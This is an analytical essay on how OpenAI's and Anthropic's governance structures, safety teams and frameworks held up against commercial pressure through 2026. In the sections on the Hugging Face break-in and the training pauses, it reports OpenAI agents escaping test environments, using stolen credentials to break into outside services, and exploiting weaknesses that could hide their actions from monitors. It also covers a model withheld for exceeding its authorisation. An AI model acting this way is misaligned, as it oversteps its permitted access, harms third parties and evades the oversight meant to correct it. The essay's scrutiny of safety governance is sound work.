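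WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate Altman's dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of products or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its authority and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. As an example of what had gone wrong, Toner later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board can do little to oversee a launch it learns about this way, even if it has the formal power to do so.

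### How the attorneys general changed the restructuring

The crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors wanted ordinary shares and a more predictable company. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025 but could have cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These terms are unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure on a safety institution, because they tied a specific sum to restructuring by a deadline.

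OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and later hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also investigated. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general then spent several months negotiating conditions. On 28 October Jennings said she would not object to the revised plan, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose it in court.

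Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or, in most cases, issue shares that carry a vote on directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company after the restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation, but cannot elect any directors.

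On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is an exception to the usual balancing in a public benefit corporation. For example, if a new model sometimes exceeds its instructions and a rival is about to launch something similar, the directors may not count lost sales when they decide whether to wait. They may still count revenue when they decide whether to put more advertising in ChatGPT.

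This is a strong rule, but it has two gaps. First, the agreement does not define a safety issue, and many decisions could be classified either way, such as whether to release a feature that keeps lonely people talking to a chatbot for hours. Second, directors could still consider competition as part of the mission. The Charter says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over how AGI turns out, so a director could sincerely vote for an early release because they believed falling behind would harm humanity.

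The agreement's other main safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the Foundation's directors. OpenAI formed it in May 2024, shortly after the leaders of its long-term safety team resigned. At first, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations. That September he left, and the committee gained the authority to delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI also said the committee would approve the safety framework used to judge new models.

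The attorneys general turned these internal arrangements into commitments to the states. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security measures.

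California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to losing control of the company, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. But the notice requirement does not give the state a veto. The agreement does not prevent the Foundation's board from giving up its Class N shares, and an attorney general who objected would still have to persuade a judge to stop it.

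### The committee's record in 2026

Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. The committee had several occasions to halt one the following year.

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and postponed some larger training runs until the end of August. It also delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, which it judged capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these delays and the decision to release the model in some detail, but does not mention the committee.

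At the end of September OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presented this as the company's decision and likewise did not mention the committee. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* discussed the model again, but said only that such decisions may go to an internal review and that the committee may oversee them.

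No vote by the committee to stop or delay a release has become public. An effective committee could still leave very little trace, because managers who expect a refusal may withdraw a model before a vote. It is equally possible that managers made release decisions themselves and told the committee afterwards. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by 11 September, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

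The agreement also explicitly gives the committee the power to halt releases, but some dangers arise earlier. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release. The committee's wider authority to order safety measures covers model development and could presumably apply to training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever tried to use it that way.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped to develop RLHF and later worked on testing AI models for the American government. In a statement, he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally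 verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has so far offered very little that outsiders could verify.

### Musk's lawsuit and the mission statement

Elon Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, saying they "stole a charity" by pursuing profit. He asked the court to reverse the restructuring, make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit and remove both men from their posts, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

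OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no condition to his gifts and had wanted a for-profit company himself, provided he could control it. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had produced about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once, and Musk said he would appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) pointed out that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit. The verdict therefore protected OpenAI's structure without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

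People who think commercial pressure changed OpenAI's mission often cite its tax filings, in which American nonprofits must describe their mission every year. Gioino (2026) traced the changes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Earlier versions referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and to being free from the need to generate a financial return. Willison (2026) compared the texts line by line in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that the filing for 2024 had cut the statement to one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

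The deletion of the safety wording from the tax filing is weak evidence, though it looks bad. The remaining sentence is close to one that has been in the Charter since 2018, and OpenAI's legal mission comes from its certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged. The attorneys general's conditions also contain far more binding language about safety than any tax filing did. The deletion of the words about financial return is stronger evidence, because OpenAI made it while negotiating to give investors uncapped returns.

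### Whether the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI defends the restructuring by arguing that the nonprofit gave up very little and became rich. It says that building advanced AI costs far more than donors will give, and that a nonprofit has no influence over AGI if its company cannot afford to compete. Taylor, the Foundation's chair, praised the new structure and acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its plan in discussions with the two states. The Foundation still appoints every director of the company. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by 2026, a quarter of the shares would be worth about $213 billion, which makes the Foundation one of the largest charities in the world.

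Critics doubt that the control is real. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooked one attempt in November 2023, but it failed, which if anything supports his view. The overlap between the two boards is another reason for doubt. Taylor chairs both, and Delaware required only two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board. When most directors sit on both boards, they would largely be dismissing themselves if they used the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors.

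Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise Not for Private Gain, a campaign that urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, he nonetheless found two "silver linings" in the outcome: the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, and the committee's power to halt a release. The deal's defenders cite the same two terms, which suggests that the terms probably have some value.

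The critics' strongest argument concerns what the nonprofit gave up. Before 2025 the mission came before profit in everything the subsidiary did, and now it has absolute priority only on safety and security. The nonprofit also lost its claim to nearly all of the very largest profits. But OpenAI's original plan, which the nonprofit's own board had agreed to consider, would have ended the nonprofit's control altogether, and two elected officials with the power to go to court prevented that.

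### The planned share listing

OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a share listing in June 2026 and told the public straight away because it expected the news to leak (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). Observers had expected a listing that year, but in November Brockman told a conference that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the listing in the first half of that year. It also reported that OpenAI had sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but was now trying to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it hoped.

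OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in the middle of this fundraising, so the need for money did not decide everything.

If OpenAI listed its shares, public shareholders could not appoint or remove directors as long as the Foundation kept its Class N shares. But they could sell, and a falling price would hurt the employees, who own shares and who defeated the board in 2023 by threatening to leave. It would also hurt the Foundation, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, a safety decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the Foundation about $21 billion.

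## OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's directors rely on staff to find out what a new model can do and whether its safeguards work. Since 2023 OpenAI has set up teams to test models for dangerous abilities, research how to control future systems, and prepare the company and the public for AGI. It has closed three of these teams. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded a fourth, which the company denies.

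### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning processing time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI needed the same chips for its products, so giving them to researchers had a commercial cost.

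In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", which was a fixed amount. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then and 500,000 two years later, for example, the team's 20,000 would have fallen from 20% of the total to 4%. People often remember the promise as bigger than it was. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* described it as a fifth of the company's total compute.

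Even so, the team apparently never got its share. About half a dozen people who knew its work told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips, and that its total allocation never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI has not published figures to the contrary.

The team published its first results in December 2023, on a method that might let people supervise machines more capable than themselves. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the team, while Izmailov had already moved to other work, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Sutskever and Leike, the team's two leaders, resigned in May. Leike wrote that "safety culture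 and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

Leike helped run the team, so his statement is good evidence that OpenAI favored products over the team when it allocated chips. But the failed attempt to dismiss Altman six months earlier had also damaged relations. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal, and Aschenbrenner was his ally. Transformer found that neither Leike nor Aschenbrenner appeared to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Some of these people might have left even if OpenAI had given them all the chips they wanted.

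Alignment research continued at OpenAI under John Schulman, one of its founders. He left in August 2024 for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

### Agreements not to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI later.

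Vox explained in May why he had faced that choice. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

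OpenAI's exit agreements are unusually well-documented evidence that the company used money to discourage criticism. They covered everyone who left, so OpenAI probably did not design them specifically for safety researchers. But because of them, outsiders could not tell whether someone who left quietly before May 2024 had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

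The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the wider world could cope with AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Brundage said he was leaving for more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish. He did not accuse OpenAI of closing the team to protect its business. OpenAI lost a group that was supposed to tell it when it was unprepared, though the group could only advise.

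Mission Alignment had even less formal power. OpenAI set it up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to explain the company's mission to employees and the public. It had six or seven people when OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, according to Platformer. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The closure attracted attention partly because of its timing. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at leading AI companies had publicly quit within the same week or so. Despite its name, Mission Alignment did not do the technical work that Superalignment had, and its closure took away nobody's power to delay a model.

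### The merger with research and the dispute over Preparedness

The changes of July 2026 affected people much closer to OpenAI's products. Johannes Heidecke had led safety systems since 2024, and his work included training models to behave as intended and testing them for dangerous abilities. When he left, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke, at first temporarily. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

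The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI had created the team in October 2023 to judge whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to design safeguards. As recently as December 2025 it had advertised for a new head of preparedness on a salary of $555,000. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company described the reorganisation as streamlining before its share listing.

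The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work among senior people by subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists, which may depend on what counts as a team. If the subject leads share a budget and produce one joint assessment of each model, OpenAI's description is fair. If they work in different groups and send Jain separate reports, "disbanded" is more accurate. OpenAI has not published enough about the arrangement for outsiders to tell.

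Constantin worried that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this, because Jain should have one. But she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, while the head of a Preparedness team would have worked full-time on catastrophic risk.

### Separate teams and dispersed staff

A separate team is more likely to catch dangers that cross subjects, because somebody there has the job of looking for them. If a new model fell just short of OpenAI's danger level in both biology and hacking, a biology expert and a hacking expert could each approve it. A team that studies both might notice that the model could break into a laboratory's computers, steal restricted data and help someone use it.

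A separate team can also disagree more effectively. Its leader doesn't need a product manager's permission to refuse to endorse a release. If the leader resigns in protest, the public may notice, as it did with Leike, and can compare what the company promised the team with what the team got. When a safety researcher inside a product group loses an argument, there is usually no such promise to check and often no public record of the argument.

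The case for dispersing safety staff is that they can help build a model rather than examine it when it is nearly finished. Ali and colleagues' interviews with ethics workers showed how badly late reviews can go. A separate team may also give everyone else an excuse to treat safety as somebody else's job. Superalignment was independent and had famous leaders and a public promise of resources, but it still did not get the chips.

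I think OpenAI could have researchers inside development to prevent problems and also a small separate team with the authority to say no. The 2026 merger makes that team's authority harder to preserve because Glaese is now responsible for research as well as safety. If Jain wants three more weeks to test a model and a research group wants to move on, the dispute first goes to someone responsible for the success of both research and safety.

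OpenAI has merged other teams too, so the reorganisation probably did not single out safety. In November 2026 it broke up its robotics team and moved the staff into research and product groups. Altman had been telling employees to abandon "side quests" as OpenAI sought more funding and prepared for its share listing, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. That still points to commercial pressure, but a general pressure to absorb any team without an obvious link to the main products.

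### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets out what its staff should do when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the same three subjects that OpenAI's spokesperson listed when denying the Financial Times report.

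The framework sets two levels for each subject, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, for example by helping a person with basic training make a known biological weapon. It is rated Critical if it could create new routes to severe harm. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

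The 2025 version added an exception for competition. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

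There is a sensible argument for this exception. If criminals can already get a rival's model to write dangerous malware, OpenAI protects few people by withholding a similar model, and it loses customers to a less careful company. But the next company can use OpenAI's release to justify its own in the same way. Each company could truthfully say that it had added only a little risk, while the whole industry moved toward the standards of its least careful member.

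Google's framework contains a similar condition about what other companies do, but OpenAI's is stricter because it requires a public announcement, so outsiders should at least be able to find out if OpenAI relaxes its rules. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the other conditions, and in July it reorganised the staff who would have to assess them.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the training pauses

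The July 2026 break-in exposed a danger that release rules could not address. OpenAI was testing its agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. Hundreds of them worked together to escape the test environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July. The press had already reported Chen's memo about the merger by then, so the merger was not a response to the attack.

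OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let work resume one project at a time. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, of the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. Other research and product work continued.

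OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on the runs it thought most dangerous. Under the new system, automated detectors continually check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. If those systems find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. The teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

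This gives some of OpenAI's safety staff the power, at least on paper, to interrupt valuable work without first winning an argument about the company's priorities. Monitoring is also expensive, and OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The system is also an argument for putting safety staff inside development, since people who did not know the training infrastructure could hardly have built it.

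In a second pause, in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems to find weak points. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The public learned this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

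OpenAI gave a limited assurance about the repairs, saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to the statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. A day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

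OpenAI presented its August pause, which followed a break-in at another company, as proof that it keeps its word. It had promised to slow or stop development if it could not make a system safe enough, and said that after the break-in "we put this commitment into action". OpenAI lost time in a close race by pausing, but the break-in had already exposed it to lawsuits and political anger, and almost any management might have paused in that position. The September pause is better evidence because a much smaller incident set it off, although by then politicians and the press were watching OpenAI closely.

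OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in the middle of its fundraising. This is the best evidence that safety can still override a commercial plan. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, especially for business customers, so we can't infer from the decision whether Jain could have blocked a model that customers would have liked.

OpenAI also reportedly moved between 5% and 10% of its compute to safety work in 2026. This could easily be more computing power than the 20% it promised Superalignment, because OpenAI had far more chips in 2026 than in July 2023. It would be a substantial commitment if it went to research into controlling future systems. If most of it went to monitoring current models, OpenAI would have needed to use much of it that way anyway to resume training.

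### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, the day training resumed, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had been among its most outspoken employees on safety. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research could keep up, and staff at several companies had taken up the idea in an open letter. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

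Balesni and Korbak were also trying to protect a way of supervising AI models. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Newer designs might let models do more of this reasoning internally, which could make them more capable but harder to supervise. In August Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models that hide their reasoning.

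A Wall Street Journal investigation, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the most detailed account of what followed. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected that the three had passed secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had been chief scientist at Redwood and had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

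OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

The three say they were given somewhat different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work, and says she asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

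All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and say they have received no written explanation of what they did wrong. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they told OpenAI's safety committee and other leaders in a letter that they had kept board members and senior executives informed about their outside contacts. Balesni says he removed company secrets from his proposal and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

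OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. The Indian Express (2026) printed the full statement, in which the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself.

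The two sides agree that some of the researchers talked to Greenblatt on Signal and that Wang had access to an executive's email. They disagree about whether anyone passed on secrets and whether OpenAI would have treated less critical employees the same way. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled, possibly for good legal reasons, so outsiders have only a general accusation to weigh against the researchers' specific denials.

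OpenAI's record makes many people doubt its account of why it fired three safety researchers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalled that Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that most people outside the company who had discussed the new firings believed the researchers. But he thought the public evidence fit anything from a pretext to misconduct that no company could tolerate.

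The dismissals have some connection to commercial interest even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and any company would try to protect it. But the design also determines whether people can read a model's reasoning, so outside safety researchers have a strong reason to ask about it. The three dismissed employees worked where those interests conflict, and they say OpenAI's rules did not make clear what they could discuss. They asked the company to put in writing how employees may work with outside safety groups.

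Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and current staff have mostly said nothing in public, either because they are afraid or because they have no complaint. Still, a safety researcher who saw three prominent colleagues lose their jobs without a clear public explanation would have good reason to be careful.

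The researchers' most specific fear, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, did not come true. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its safety work from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's leaders also said they strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

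The new arrangement gives less assurance that employees can speak freely. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

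California sued OpenAI that same month. Rob Bonta, the attorney general who had negotiated the restructuring a year earlier, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the cause was a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI will presumably cite its pauses in its defence. But a lawsuit can force a company to produce internal documents and make its managers testify under oath, which no departing researcher could do.

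## Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Jan Leike and John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, which seven other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) says that Dario Amodei, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues over disagreements about safety. They quit in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and all seven were still at Anthropic when it prepared to list its shares in 2026.

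### The case for joining the race

Anthropic's founders believed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but they set out to build it because they reasoned that other companies would do so regardless, and that it was better to have careful people among the leaders. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei repeated the claim that others would build it whatever Anthropic did. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using this claim to rule out doing very much about the danger.

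Amodei calls the second half of the argument a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, then relies on competition for staff and customers to make other companies copy it. In November 2026 he wrote that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he said, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the tactic but pointed out that Anthropic's rivals also copy its speed. He argued that a company could set a good example from second place without pushing everyone else to go faster.

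Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. This suggests that one company's restraint achieves little. The episode also shows that Anthropic was once willing to give up a lead, though it did so when it had few customers and little revenue to lose.

Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Anthropic's prospectus, reported that revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2025 to more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic had also committed to spending over $800 billion on data centres and computing. A company with commitments that large cannot easily stop selling. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that competitive pressure could pull it away from its mission.

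### Who votes on what

The founders expected this kind of pressure and designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to resist it. In 2023 Anthropic changed its charter to create a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust could hold. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the LTBT as a "purpose trust". Its five trustees manage it for the sake of a purpose, rather than for particular people as in an ordinary trust. At first the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and that number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

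Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, set out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
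| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the total. If Class A shareholders have one billion votes, the Class F share carries about 1.004 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 500 million Class A shares, the Class F share rises to about 1.506 billion votes. Investors therefore cannot dilute the founders' control by buying more stock. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

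Amodei and the six other founders jointly control the Class F share. Each has one vote on how to use it, so four can normally decide. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A shareholders. For instance, if the founders tied three to three with one abstaining, the public would decide.

Founders often keep control of technology companies by issuing more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had done so. Anthropic differs from most of them because its founders cannot choose most of the board. The company stated in the filing that its Class A shareholders generally cannot change the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

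This protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want it to release a model sooner, but they can still pressure the company by selling their shares, as OpenAI's shareholders can.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust faces a more serious threat from inside the company. In the early years, Anthropic published few details of the trust's legal terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later described the company's charter, obtained from the state of Delaware, which required a special threshold of votes to change the trust's powers. This was mildly reassuring, but the writer thought the earlier concerns still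 stood.

The listing gave the founders more votes but not control of the trust. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which went through the final prospectus, reported that the Class T share has conditions for amendment that are separate from the rules for ordinary votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

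If Mowshowitz is right, employees could decide whether the trust keeps its power. They may be the best people to decide, since many joined Anthropic because of its position on safety and they know more about its models than any outside shareholder. But they also own shares. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023, when many of them stood to make money from a share sale.

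There is a reasonable argument for letting someone overrule the trustees. Trustees with no money at stake may be independent, but they can also be wrong, and Anthropic would have no remedy if nobody could overrule them. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) about an arrangement at Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that Unilever then owned. Its independent directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it cost Unilever, and Unilever could not easily remove them. In the dispute that followed, American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings from Unilever. But Anthropic's founders, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, would help decide when the trustees are wrong.

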